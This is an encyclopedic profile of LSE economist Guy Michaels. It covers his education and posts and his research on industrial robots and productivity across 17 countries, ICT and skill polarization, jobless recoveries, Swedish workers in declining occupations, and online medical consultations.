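# Guy Michaels: career and research on technology, work and cities

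## Education, posts, co-authors and public writing

Guy Michaels is a labor and urban economist who holds the rank of associate professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). He also directs a research programme on neighbourhoods at the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), an applied economics institute within the school. His web page lists his fields as labor, urban and development economics. Researchers who study automation mostly know him for "Robots at Work", an article he wrote with Georg Graetz. A first version came out in 2015, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published it as its lead article in December 2018. People had long argued about robots and jobs, but Graetz and Michaels wrote in 2015 that there had been "no systematic empirical analysis" of what robots were already doing to the economy. They assembled data for 17 countries and found that robots had raised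 productivity without a detectable fall in total hours worked.

Only four of the 16 journal articles that Michaels lists deal directly with technology and jobs. The others are about cities, floods, oil, trade and, in one case, divorce. His articles share a method more than a subject. He looks for an accident of history, geography or biology that affected one group but not a similar one.

### Career

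Michaels earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, magna cum laude, from Tel Aviv University in 2000 and a PhD in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2006, according to his profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. His advisers at MIT were Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist, who both later won Nobel prizes in economics. Angrist won his for work on natural experiments of the kind just described.

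He seems to have gone to LSE more or less directly. His draft paper *The Division of Labor, Coordination, and the Demand for Information Processing*, dated August 2006, already listed the LSE economics department as his address. He was an associate professor by July 2015, when the website Robohub published Graetz and Michaels's article *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*.

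Michaels also works at LSE's Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), which dates from 1990. LSE (2025) announced £9.2 million of research council money for the centre's next five years of work. As of November 2026, Centre for Economic Performance's *People* page lists Michaels as director of the Neighbourhoods programme and a member of the Labour and Urban groups, with Alan Manning as director of Labour. Michaels's staff profile, Centre for Economic Performance's *Guy Michaels*, has "Programme Director, Neighbourhoods" in its heading, but the biography underneath is out of date and gives the Labour Markets programme instead. RFBerlin's *Guy Michaels*, a profile at a research institute that he joined as a fellow in July 2025, describes Neighbourhoods as a "new" programme, which would explain the outdated biography. According to Centre for Economic Performance's *Neighbourhoods* page, the programme's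 researchers study schools, policing, parks and housing, and in poorer countries also informal settlements and environmental hazards.

He is an associate editor of the *Economic Journal*. His profiles at The Conversation and IZA, a network of labor economists that he joined in May 2016, also list him on the editorial board of the *Review of Economic Studies*. His CEP and RFBerlin profiles don't mention that post, so he may have left it.

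The *Economic Journal* also published Michaels's article on what happens in the long run to places that specialize in a natural resource. The article won the Austin Robinson Memorial Prize for 2011, which goes to the journal's best paper of the year by an author within five years of finishing a PhD.

### The thesis and its methods

Michaels's 2006 dissertation, *Essays in labor economics*, consists of three essays on income inequality and the demand for skill. In the first, he uses the building of the US Interstate Highway System to study how trade changes the demand for skilled workers. The second is about office clerks and early information technology, and the third, written with Elizabeth Ananat, is about divorce and mothers' incomes.

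Suppose that bakeries with electric ovens sell 50 more loaves a day than bakeries without them. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way to fit a line relating an outcome to its possible causes, would put the effect of an oven at 50 loaves, even if only bakeries that were already busy could afford one. Now suppose that a river runs through the town and that, because of an old county boundary, only bakeries on the east bank can claim an oven subsidy. If the two banks are otherwise alike, economists call this a natural experiment, meaning that an event or rule outside the researcher's control exposes some people or places to a change and spares similar ones.

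Suppose 60 percent of the eastern bakeries buy ovens and 20 percent of the western ones do. Average sales are 108 loaves in the east and 100 in the west. The extra 8 loaves per bakery must come from the extra 40 percent of bakeries that bought an oven because of the subsidy, so an oven adds 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 loaves for those bakeries, not 50. The river bank is an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the suspected cause (ovens) but affects the outcome (loaves) only through it. The estimate depends on that last condition, which the data can never fully prove. If the east bank also got a new bridge that year, the figure of 20 would no longer isolate the effect of ovens.

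The divorce essay uses the sex of a woman's first child to study how divorce affects income. Women who divorce differ in many ways from women who stay married, so comparing their incomes reveals little about the effect of divorce itself. But a first marriage is somewhat more likely to end if the first child is a girl, and the child's sex is close to random. Bedard and Deschênes had the same idea in a separate study, *Sex Preferences, Marital Dissolution, and the Economic Status of Women*. In the 1980 US census, they found that the rate of marital dissolution was 4 percent higher among women whose firstborn was a girl. This difference is small, so this kind of study needs a sample as large as a census.

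Michaels reported in the thesis that divorce has little effect on a woman's average household income but makes it more likely that her household ends up in the poorest quarter. The journal version, *The Effect of Marital Breakup on the Income Distribution of Women* (Ananat and Michaels, 2008), estimated the effect at different points of the income distribution and found that divorce raises the odds of a very high income as well as a very low one. The average does not show this spread because some women make up for the husband's lost earnings through child support, welfare, sharing a household or working more, while others do not.

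The result is valid only if a firstborn daughter affects the mother's income solely through the breakup of the marriage, and not, for instance, by changing how many more children the couple has. It also describes only marriages whose survival depends on the sex of a child, and these may not be typical.

The clerks essay has no coin toss in it. Michaels wanted to know whether splitting production into many specialized jobs creates a need for people who keep track of it all. To test this he needed a number for how finely an industry divides its labor, and he used

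complexity = 1 − Σ sₖ²

where sₖ is the share of an industry's workers in occupation k. He left out managers, clerks, accountants and auditors, so that the measure would reflect the work of making things and not the paperwork around it. An industry in which everyone does the same job scores 0, and one with ten occupations of equal size scores 0.9. Textile and clothing makers come out low on this scale and makers of transportation equipment high.

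More complex industries employ more clerks. Michaels conceded that this correlation alone cannot show which causes which, so he looked at when the changes happened. Between 1880 and 1910, telephones, typewriters and vertical filing spread through American offices. Clerks rose from about 1 percent of manufacturing workers to over 6 percent, while their pay relative to production workers held steady. If the cause had been a surplus of people looking for office work, clerks' relative pay should have dropped, so employers probably wanted more clerks. The growth was also faster in industries that were already complex in 1880, before most of the equipment arrived. One standard deviation more complexity in 1880 was associated with a clerk share 1 to 2 percentage points higher in 1910.

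The pattern reversed after computers arrived. Between 1960 and 2000, clerks' share of manufacturing jobs fell from 14.4 to 11.4 percent, their relative pay fell too, and complex industries cut clerks faster than simple ones did.

His model explains both episodes by the falling price of office equipment. At first, the lower price makes it worthwhile for firms to run on written records, which requires clerks to work the machines. Once most firms run that way, a further drop in price lets the machines replace the clerks. Data from Mexico in 1990 fit the model reasonably well. Mexican industries were on average less complex than American ones and had fewer clerks. Complexity was also more strongly associated with clerical jobs in Mexico than in the United States, where the association had been stronger in earlier decades.

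The evidence is still weaker than in the divorce essay. Firms were growing larger in the decades around 1900, and although Michaels found no link between clerks and plant size, he could not rule out an effect of firm size. He had no figures on computers by industry for the later period, so he used the number of computer staff as a proxy. The essay became a CEP discussion paper in 2007, and Michaels still lists it under older unpublished papers.

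The clerks' story also illustrates two terms that economists often use in this area. Skill-biased technological change is technology that raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. The typewriter years seem to fit this description, since clerks earned almost twice as much as other manufacturing workers in 1890, when few people had finished high school. Job polarization is a fall in demand for middle-skilled workers relative to both high-skilled and low-skilled ones. Economists usually count clerical work as middle-skilled today, so computers that replace clerks contribute to polarization. The difference matters to someone deciding how long to stay in school, because under polarization a moderate amount of education can lead to jobs that are disappearing.

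### Co-authors

Michaels wrote two of his 16 journal articles alone and five with Ferdinand Rauch, his most frequent co-author. Three of those five are about why towns stay where they are over very long periods, what floods do to cities, and how planned neighborhoods in Tanzania turned out. The last two of these also had other co-authors. Stephen Redding co-wrote the remaining two articles, one on the link between urbanization and the move of workers out of farming, and one on the tasks that workers in American cities performed between 1880 and 2000. Michaels and Rauch also have a working paper on ancient ports with Richard Hornbeck.

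Graetz, who was an economist at Uppsala University in Sweden when "Robots at Work" first came out, co-wrote three articles with Michaels that make up most of Michaels's work on automation. In addition to the robots paper, the two studied whether modern technology explains recoveries in which output returns but jobs do not. With three other co-authors, they studied what happens to individual workers whose occupation shrinks. Michaels wrote only one article with John Van Reenen, jointly with Ashwini Natraj, but it is important for this subject. They tested whether information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, had polarized the demand for skills in eleven countries over 25 years.

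Amanda Dahlstrand is a newer co-author. She was part of the Tanzania team and has since worked with Michaels and Nestor Le Nestour on how online medical consultations compare with in-person visits.

### Writing for general readers

Most of his popular writing has appeared in *CentrePiece*, CEP's magazine, usually as a short version of a research paper. RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists "The shrinking middle" (2010) on ICT and skills, a brief piece on jobless recoveries (2017), "When machines replace people" (2019) on declining occupations and "The doctor will see you now" (2025) on online consultations. He has also written about cities for the public, including "Why towns could be stuck in the wrong place" for the World Economic Forum.

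Michaels's 2015 article on robots, written with Graetz, appeared in more outlets than his other public writing. It ran in *CentrePiece* and on an LSE blog, and the economics site VoxEU published a version. The World Economic Forum republished the VoxEU version under a new title, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, and Robohub ran it with light changes in July. In the *CentrePiece* version, Graetz and Michaels explain to readers with no economics how robots could raise productivity while leaving total hours worked about the same. A robot reduces the hours of human work a factory needs for each unit it makes. It also lowers the factory's costs and so its prices, customers buy more, and the firm hires people to meet the extra demand.

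Graetz and Michaels wrote that fears of robots destroying jobs on a large scale "have not materialised", but added in the same passage that robots seemed to reduce the employment of low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled ones. They expected the benefits to continue as robots gained new abilities, but warned of diminishing returns. The finding on jobs rested on data that stopped in 2007, which a reader in 2015 could easily have missed. The Robohub version came closest to addressing this. It added that preliminary figures for later years showed more robots doing a wider range of tasks. Graetz and Michaels took this as a sign that robots would go on improving productivity, but did not extend the finding on jobs to those years.

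Michaels lists no paper on artificial intelligence, and there is no known public statement by him on generative AI, AI risk or AI policy.

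## Industrial robots: evidence from industries in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, measured automation by counting industrial robots. Economists had previously relied mostly on indirect measures, such as how routine a job's tasks were. An industrial robot in their data is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine arm or manipulator that moves in three or more axes. This definition includes a welding arm in a car plant but not a conveyor belt or a cash machine.

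### The model

The article starts with a model in which firms can give some tasks to robots but need people for the rest. Adopting robots has a fixed cost, such as the cost of redesigning a production line, so only firms with enough suitable work do it. When robots get cheaper, more firms adopt them. This raises labor productivity, which is output (value added) per hour worked.

Employment can go either way, depending on whether the extra sales from lower prices create more work than the robots take over. A textbook formula that leaves out the fixed cost shows what decides the outcome:

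change in employment (%) ≈ s × (η − σ) × fall in robot price (%)

Here s is robots' share of a firm's costs. The customers' response, η, is the percentage by which sales rise when the product gets 1 percent cheaper. The firms' response, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of robots to workers rises when robots get 1 percent cheaper.

Suppose robots make up 10 percent of a firm's costs and their price falls by 10 percent. If σ is 1, employment rises by about 0.5 percent when η is 1.5 and falls by about 0.5 percent when η is 0.5. The model therefore predicts higher productivity but not whether employment will rise or fall.

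### The data

The robot data come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that collects data on deliveries by country and industry. The federation assumes that a robot works for exactly 12 years. Graetz and Michaels instead assumed that 10 percent of the robot stock wears out each year. They combined the robot data with EU KLEMS, a database of output, hours and capital by industry.

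The result is panel data, which follow the same units over time. Each unit is a country-industry pair, such as German chemicals. There are 238 pairs, covering 14 industries in each of 17 countries. Fourteen of the countries are European, and the others are the United States, South Korea and Australia. The data run from 1993 to 2007.

Average robot density, the number of industrial robots per million hours worked, rose from 0.58 to 1.48 over that time. If a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, 1.48 is still fewer than three robots per thousand workers. Density differed greatly between industries. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) report in *Robots at Work?*, a critique of the article, that it rose from 5.36 to 13.42 in transport equipment and from 0.01 to 0.03 in construction.

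Because the increases in robot density were so uneven, Graetz and Michaels ranked the country-industry pairs by increase and used each pair's percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the increase itself. Most of the coefficients below therefore compare a pair at the top of the ranking with one at the bottom.

### Two instruments

Robots and productivity could be correlated even if robots did not raise productivity. For example, high productivity tends to come with high wages, which give firms a reason to buy robots. Graetz and Michaels tried to address this problem with two instrumental variables, both of which describe American industries in 1980, before modern robots were common.

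The first instrument is the share of an industry's hours that people worked in occupations robots could later replace. The robotics federation lists what robots are used for, such as welding, painting and packing. If an occupation's title matched at least one of these uses, all its hours counted as replaceable. The second instrument is how much of an industry's work consisted of reaching and handling, movements that robots typically perform.

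Graetz and Michaels had doubts about both instruments, which share a weakness. An industry gets the same value in every country, so neither instrument can separate the effect of robots from anything else that happened to that industry everywhere. For instance, factories with a lot of welding and packing may also have faced more foreign competition. The article's regressions adjust for initial wages and for capital, including ICT, but they cannot adjust for factors that were not measured.

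### From a ranking to 0.36 percentage points a year

For their main calculation, Graetz and Michaels used a cautious OLS coefficient of 0.35 rather than an estimate from the instruments. The regression behind it allows every country and every industry its own trend, so in effect it compares carmakers in one country with carmakers in another rather than with farms. A coefficient of 0.35 means that productivity grew by about 42 percent more over the 14 years at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. Most of their other estimates were larger, including a coefficient of about 1 from the first instrument.

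They then estimated how productive industries would have been in 2007 if robot density had not increased. Robot-using industries would have been about 16 percent less productive, which is what the coefficient implies for a drop of roughly half the ranking, since 1 − e^(−0.35 × 0.5) ≈ 0.16. The loss for the whole economy would have been smaller, about 5.1 percent, because most people work in other industries. Spread over 14 years, this is 5.1 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 percentage points a year. Labor productivity grew by about 2.4 percent a year on average, so robots would account for about 15 percent of that growth.

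The abstract of Graetz and Michaels's journal article gives the figure as 0.36. The 2015 draft and the abstract of the accepted manuscript in LSE's online repository give 0.37, so both numbers are in circulation. Either is large for a single type of machine. For comparison, Bekhtiar and colleagues cite an estimate by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that steam engines added about 0.35 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1910.

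### Prices, wages and jobs

Robots also raised total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labor or capital cannot explain, and lowered output prices. Graetz and Michaels found a small positive effect on wages. Bekhtiar and colleagues reran the OLS regressions in February 2021 with the original controls and found that wages had grown by about 4 percent more at the top of the robot ranking than at the bottom. The additional gains in productivity shrank, however, as the increases in robot density got larger.

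The data show no clear fall in total hours, but they do not rule one out. In a nearly identical regression that Bekhtiar and colleagues ran with the first instrument, the coefficient on hours is −0.47 with a standard error of 0.32. This is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the margin of error runs from a very large fall in hours to a modest rise.

Low-skilled workers were the clearest losers. In the February 2021 rerun, their share of hours fell by 5.7 percentage points more at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. The shares of middle-skilled and high-skilled workers rose, but not by statistically significant amounts. This pattern fits skill-biased technological change. The first draft, *Robots at Work* (2015), reported some evidence of losses among middle-skilled workers, but the abstract of the published article no longer mentions them.

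### Does it make sense to compare factories with farms?

Bekhtiar and colleagues made the most detailed challenge to these results, using code that Graetz and Michaels shared. They first objected to the ranking, which spaces country-industry pairs evenly even though most added almost no robots between 1993 and 2007. They calculated that the median pair had added only 0.087 more robots per million hours than the pair at the 5th percentile, while the pair at the 95th percentile had added 7.823 more than the median. The second gap is about 90 times as large as the first, but both count as 45 percentiles in the ranking.

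Taken literally, a coefficient of 0.35 means that a rise of 45 percentiles brings about 17 percent higher productivity. In the lower half of the ranking, an industry could get that gain from 0.087 robots per million hours, or about one robot for every 6,400 full-time workers, which is an implausibly large effect for one robot. The ranking also affects how to interpret the diminishing gains, because any straight line through the percentiles implies that each additional robot adds less.

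Graetz and Michaels used percentiles because the raw increases are so skewed and noisy that a few extremely robot-heavy industries could determine the result. The critics' own tests support this choice. The F-statistic measures how strongly an instrument predicts robot adoption, and researchers usually want it to be above 10. Bekhtiar and colleagues got 34.4 for the first instrument with percentiles and only 5.2 with raw increases.

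They also found that the choice of industries mattered more than the ranking. Ten of the 14 industries are in manufacturing or mining. The other four are agriculture, construction, utilities, and education and research, which together added an average of 0.032 robots per million hours, against 1.799 in manufacturing and mining. If the two groups differ in other ways, the regression can wrongly attribute those differences to robots. The groups did differ in hours worked, which fell by about 16 percent in manufacturing and mining over the period and rose by about 2 percent in the other four industries.

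The table shows estimates by Bekhtiar and colleagues with and without the four industries. The estimates use the first instrument and add controls for trade and workforce age, since firms short of middle-aged workers may have more reason to automate. The wage regressions also adjust for changes in the share of women.

| Effect of moving from the bottom to the top of the robot ranking | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining |
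|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity (log change) | 1.207* | 0.614* |
| TFP (log change) | 0.905* | 0.716* |
| Output prices (log change) | −0.879* | −0.496 |
| Hours worked (log change) | −0.682* | 0.617 |
| Average wages (log change) | 0.049 | −0.054* |
| Low-skilled share of hours (percentage points) | −13.7* | −0.5 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The effect on labor productivity halves but does not disappear. The results for workers change much more. Among industries that adopted robots, there is no sign that low-skilled workers lost ground, and some of the other estimates suggest that middle-skilled workers did, which would be closer to job polarization. Wages fell slightly. The coefficient on hours changes from significantly negative to positive but statistically insignificant. A positive coefficient would mean only that hours shrank less in manufacturing industries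 with more robots. It almost vanishes after adjusting for changes in output and prices, which fits the model, where cheaper products attract more customers.

The second instrument, the amount of reaching and handling in an industry's work, looks worse. Across all 14 industries, more reaching and handling went with more robot adoption, the relationship Graetz and Michaels intended to use, but within manufacturing it went with less. An instrument has to affect adoption in the same direction throughout the sample, and this one does not, so the estimates that depend on it deserve little weight.

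The headline result is more robust. With the ten industries and separate trends for each country and industry, Bekhtiar and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.374, close to the original 0.35. They put the economy-wide contribution of robots at 3.5 percent instead of 5.1, or 0.25 percentage points a year instead of 0.36. Most of the drop seems to come from no longer crediting robots with gains in industries that barely use them. Their preferred estimate from the first instrument puts the contribution at 4.4 percent. The 1.207 in the table would imply 13.5 percent, which they considered unreasonably high.

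Bekhtiar and colleagues softened their conclusions over time. In February 2021, they wrote that the original effects "collapse" when the comparison includes only industries with many robots, although the productivity effect returned once they adjusted for the age of the workforce. By December, they described a smaller but real effect on productivity; the table uses figures from that version. The final version, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2024), published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, also roughly halves the productivity effect.

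### After 2007

Graetz and Michaels's data end just before the financial crisis. In *Robots at work*, Almeida and Sequeira (2023) applied a similar method to 25 countries and 13 industries from 1997 to 2017. Ten of the countries, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe, were new to the analysis. Their results for 1997 to 2007 were close to the original ones. For 2008 to 2017, their OLS coefficient dropped from 0.55 to 0.13, and their estimate with the replaceable-hours instrument dropped from 0.80 to 0.28.

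They express these results as 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points of annual productivity growth in the first decade and 1.3 to 2.8 in the second. These figures measure the gap between the top and the bottom of the robot ranking, not the contribution of robots to a whole economy, so they are not directly comparable with the much smaller figure of 0.36.

The source of the gains changed as well. In the first decade, productivity rose mainly because industries with more robots produced more. In the second, the effect on output was close to zero, and hours worked fell in the instrumental-variable estimates. Almeida and Sequeira connect this to what Daron Acemoglu calls "so-so" technology, which replaces workers without being much more productive than they were. If that is right, the original study's reassuring account, in which growing sales make up for the hours that robots save, may apply only to the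 period it covered.

The crisis complicates this reading because demand for cars and machinery, the industries with the most robots, collapsed in 2008 and 2009. That would depress their measured productivity whatever the robots did. Bekhtiar and colleagues found much lower productivity estimates when they included those two years, so they looked at 2010 to 2015 instead. They got a coefficient of 0.749 for manufacturing and mining, slightly above their 0.614 for the earlier period, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant, partly because the newer data had less detail on the workforce. Almeida and Sequeira's result also weakens under a stricter calculation of the margin of error: one of their two productivity measures no longer shows a significant effect after 2008. The gains from robots may well have shrunk, but a temporary slump could explain part of the drop.

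### Job losses in the United States

The best-known evidence that robots destroy jobs comes from *Robots and Jobs* (2017), which Michaels's former adviser Acemoglu wrote with Restrepo. They used the same federation's robot data to compare local labor markets across the United States, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent.

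This does not directly contradict Graetz and Michaels, because the two studies compare different things. Graetz and Michaels averaged over 17 countries, of which the United States is only one. They also compared industries, so their estimate would miss the jobs lost when a restaurant closes because the car plant next door has laid off its workers. A comparison of local areas includes those losses. Comparing industries can also mislead when a car industry with many robots takes customers from its competitors abroad. Work then increases in one country and decreases in another, and the difference looks like a gain from robots. For this reason, Bekhtiar and colleagues concluded that industry data cannot settle how robots affect employment in a whole economy.

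Results also differed in Germany, which has far more robots than most countries. Bekhtiar and colleagues cite a study by Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors in which robots eliminated jobs in German manufacturing, but new jobs in services fully offset the losses. Although total employment did not fall, workers who had to switch firms or industries typically earned less, while those who stayed with their firm earned more.

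*Robots and wages* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found that the average effect of robots on wages was close to zero and statistically insignificant. It found little sign overall that researchers or journals favor particular results, but negative estimates seem more likely to be reported in papers about the United States. This selection may explain some of the gap between the American results and the rest, though the meta-analysis covers wages and not jobs.

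## Computers, recessions, shrinking occupations and online doctors

Few industries outside manufacturing use many robots, but nearly all have bought computers. Michaels studied computers before robots, and for both he compared data on industries across rich countries. He later used records of individuals, first Swedish workers and then Swedish patients.

### Computers and middle-educated workers

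In *Has ICT polarized skill demand?* (2014), Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen tested an idea from a 2003 article by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Computers can take over routine tasks, such as much of a bank clerk's work. They help people who do analytical work, such as doctors and consultants, and make little difference to cleaners or taxi drivers. If this is right, industries that invested heavily in ICT should have shifted wage spending from middle-educated workers to graduates, with little effect on the least educated.

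In the working-paper version, Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010) used 208 country-industry pairs from the United States, Japan and nine Western European countries. They measured how each pair changed between 1980 and 2004. A simplified version of their equation is

change in wage share = a + b × change in ICT intensity

The wage share is the percentage of an industry's total wages that goes to one education group. ICT intensity is ICT capital as a percentage of value added. The constant a is the expected change in an industry whose ICT intensity stayed the same. Most people in the middle group finished high school and may have had some college or vocational training, but have no degree.

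For this middle group, b was about −0.8 after adjusting for other capital, output growth and each country's own trend. So when an industry's ICT intensity rose by one extra percentage point, the middle group's share of wages tended to fall by about 0.8 points. For graduates b was about 0.5, and for the least educated it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Michaels and colleagues also ran a simpler version separately for each of the eleven countries. The middle group's coefficient was negative in all of them, and the graduates' coefficient was positive in all but Japan.

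However, middle-educated workers' share of wages rose by 8.7 points on average, probably because many more people were getting a mid-level education. The estimates imply that ICT intensity rose by only about 2 points in the average industry, enough to lower the middle group's share by about 1.6 points. The group's gains slowed over time, and its share fell between 1998 and 2004.

ICT also explains only a modest part of the rising demand for graduates. Graduates' share of wages rose by 10 points, from about 14 to 24 percent. In the simplest regression, ICT accounts for 1.3 of those points, or 13 percent of the rise, and the other 8.7 are unrelated to it. Adding the adjustments lowers ICT's contribution to 8.5 percent. The abstract of the published article gives a higher figure, "up to a quarter", for technologies in general. Estimates that high come either from adding research spending in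 industries that trade internationally or from using each industry's 1980 level of ICT use in the United States as an instrument.

Michaels and colleagues had "no compelling natural experiment" and described their results mainly as correlations. When they let each industry have its own trend, all the estimates became statistically insignificant. The ICT data therefore can't separate the effect of computers from anything else that happened to an industry, such as banking, in every country at once. The main productivity estimate in the robots article remained significant in the same test.

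Trade was one possible explanation, and industries that traded more did polarize more, but that link faded when Michaels and colleagues adjusted for research spending. They noted that trade could still matter indirectly, because foreign competition may push firms to innovate.

### Recoveries without jobs

Technology could replace workers gradually or in bursts. In the two years after a recession, US employment typically grew by a little over 5 percent before 1990, but it has grown by just under 1 percent since. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu proposed that firms permanently drop routine jobs during recessions and the people who lose them are slow to move into other work.

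In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Graetz and Michaels tested whether this explanation holds outside the United States. If it does, recoveries in other rich countries should have become jobless too, since those countries have also lost middle-skilled jobs, with technology as one likely cause. The study covers 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries. Graetz and Michaels counted a year as a recession year if GDP shrank for most of it, and the next two years as the recovery. They compared recoveries up to 1985 with later ones.

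After 1985, recoveries in the 17 countries became slower but not especially jobless. GDP growth in the first recovery year was significantly weaker than before, by 1.1 percentage points. Hours worked over the two recovery years grew by about 0.7 percent less than before 1985, and neither year's change was statistically significant. The shortfall in the United States was about 3.6 percent.

Graetz and Michaels also compared industries with many routine jobs, such as finance and retail, with industries that have few, such as education and transport. In the United States, first-year growth in hours fell by a further 2 percentage points in an industry one standard deviation more routine than average. Across all 17 countries, the further drop was 0.3 points, again statistically insignificant. Industries where robots could replace more of the work did not recover more slowly after 1985 either.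 Industries that used a lot of ICT showed some sign of a slower first year.

This is fairly good evidence against a general link between technology and jobless recoveries, but it is not very precise. The margin of error for all 17 countries includes a first-year slowdown of more than a percentage point. The measure of routine work is also based on American jobs in 1980. After 1985, routine-intensive industries lost ground over the long run in the United States but not elsewhere, so the measure may capture exposure to technology less well abroad. But Graetz and Michaels found that the measure was as closely related to ICT use in other countries as in the United States.

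They left the American exception unexplained. US firms may adopt technology differently, or the cause may be policy and institutions, such as longer unemployment benefits or weaker unions. Even in the US, middle-skilled workers in routine-intensive industries did not fare noticeably worse than other workers in recent recessions, which is evidence against technology as the cause. The American pattern is also based on only three recessions after 1985.

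### Swedish workers in shrinking occupations

An industry's totals don't show whether a typist who leaves the job retires, becomes an office manager or never works again. To find out what happens to such workers, Edin, Evans and colleagues, including Graetz and Michaels, followed 877,324 Swedes who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. Their paper, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), uses records that run until 2013, when the oldest of these workers were 64.

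The researchers identified shrinking occupations from the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes hundreds of occupations and forecasts their growth. They counted an occupation as declining if its American employment fell by more than 25 percent between the mid-1980s and 2016. Declining occupations included typists, telephone operators, welders and butchers. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that would later decline, and 8 percent worked in occupations whose decline the researchers could link to technology.

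The study of Swedish workers uses American data because the handbook separates typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. The Swedish occupation codes after 1990 are too coarse for that. Using American data also avoids some circularity, because whatever changed Swedish workers' earnings could also have changed how many Swedes worked in each occupation.

Workers aren't randomly assigned to occupations, so Edin and colleagues compared workers of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings. They checked this comparison against tests that men took when they enlisted for military service. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on cognitive skills than other men, but the gap was only 0.015 standard deviations among otherwise similar men. In a stricter comparison, they also adjusted for an occupation's typical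 lifetime earnings, its past growth, the official forecast from 1986, and the broad occupation and industry.

| Effect of starting in a declining occupation, 1986–2013 | Similar workers | Similar workers in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Years employed | −0.49 | −0.19* |
| Total earnings | −5% | −2% |
| Chance of working in the same occupation in 2013 (percentage points) | −11 | −4.5 |
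| Years employed, lowest-paid third | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Total earnings, lowest-paid third | −11% | −8% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The average worker in the sample had a job for 23.4 of the 28 years, so half a year is about 2 percent of a career. The published version, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), also reports average earnings losses of no more than 2 to 5 percent. These losses are small compared with the decline of the occupations themselves, where employment fell roughly 20 to 33 percent relative to other occupations. The stricter comparison gives smaller losses partly because similar occupations tend to shrink together, which leaves a smaller difference to measure.

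Many workers seem to have avoided large losses by changing occupation. Even in the whole sample, about 70 percent had left their 1985 occupation or stopped working by 2013. An occupation can therefore shrink substantially if people leave a little sooner and employers hire fewer replacements. The losses built up gradually but were larger in the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s, so Jaimovich and Siu's account may be partly right even in a country without jobless recoveries.

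### Why the lowest-paid lost most

Workers who earned the least within their own occupation in 1985 lost about twice as much as the average worker, or more (bottom rows of the table). For the best-paid third, the estimates range from a small loss to a small gain.

A standard model of occupational choice predicts the opposite. If changing jobs costs nothing, the best typists should lose the most when demand for typing falls, because few of them are equally good at something else. A poor typist gives up little by becoming a poor cashier. Edin and colleagues write the loss a worker can expect as

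expected loss = loss if staying − p × (loss if staying − loss if switching)

where p is the probability of switching. Suppose that staying in typing costs 20 percent of earnings and that every typist has an even chance of switching. A good typist who quickly finds work as a cashier loses only 4 percent by switching, so the expected loss is 20 − 0.5 × 16 = 12 percent. A weaker typist who spends months looking for work loses 18 percent by switching and can expect to lose 20 − 0.5 × 2 = 19 percent.

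The Swedish results fit a model in which switching occupations is harder for people who would also earn little in their next one. The lowest-paid third left declining occupations more often than the middle third. In the model, layoffs cause this. The lowest-paid third also spent about 63 more days unemployed than similar workers in occupations that weren't declining, but unemployment and state retraining account for only 22 percent of their lost working time. Some may have looked for work without benefits, paid for their own training or given up on working, but the records don't show which.

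### How far the Swedish result carries

Edin and colleagues argue that their averages probably overstate the losses. Technology raised incomes in the rest of the economy, so part of the gap between typists and other workers reflects the other workers' gains. This argument would fail if former typists crowded into similar jobs and held down pay there, because the comparison group would then be losing too. To test this, they dropped broad occupational groups that contained both declining and other occupations. The estimated losses rose only slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

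Sweden also has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people find new work. An earlier version of the study included American workers and found similarly modest average losses, though the estimates were less precise. Losses from mass layoffs are generally larger, probably because a plant closure leaves workers no time to adjust and also hurts the local economy.

The study also contains one of the few passages on AI in Michaels's work. Edin and colleagues wrote in November 2022 that if machine learning improved rapidly, occupations might shrink faster than in the past and job opportunities might worsen overall. They added that earlier declines had largely spared the most skilled occupations. Professionals who have invested heavily in skills for a single occupation could lose more than the typists and welders did.

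### Industry data and individual records

The Swedish records help to interpret the ICT study, because industry data cannot show what happens to clerks when an industry shifts its wage spending from them to graduates. The clerks may lose their livelihoods, retire or find other work. The Swedish results suggest that most workers coped reasonably well, but that a modest average loss can hide serious losses among people who already earned little.

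The Swedish study follows the careers of people who already had jobs in 1985, so it leaves out someone who finished school in 1995 and would have become a typist if firms had still been hiring typists. Industry totals reflect that missing job but don't show what the person did instead.

Studies using either kind of data compare people or industries that were more exposed to a change with others that were less exposed, so they can't show what technology did to the economy as a whole. The comparison would come out the same whether computers raised or lowered everyone's wages by 10 percent.

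### Online doctors

The studies so far are about workers and barely cover whether customers get as good a service when technology changes how people deliver it. Dahlstrand, Le Nestour and Michaels (2024) studied this question for primary care doctors in Sweden in *Online versus In-Person Services*.

Patients who see a doctor in person may be sicker than those who consult one online, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. In this study, nurses directed patients to online or in-person consultations. Some nurses chose online consultations more often than others, and patients were assigned to nurses effectively at random. The nurse therefore serves as an instrumental variable, like the river bank in the bakery example.

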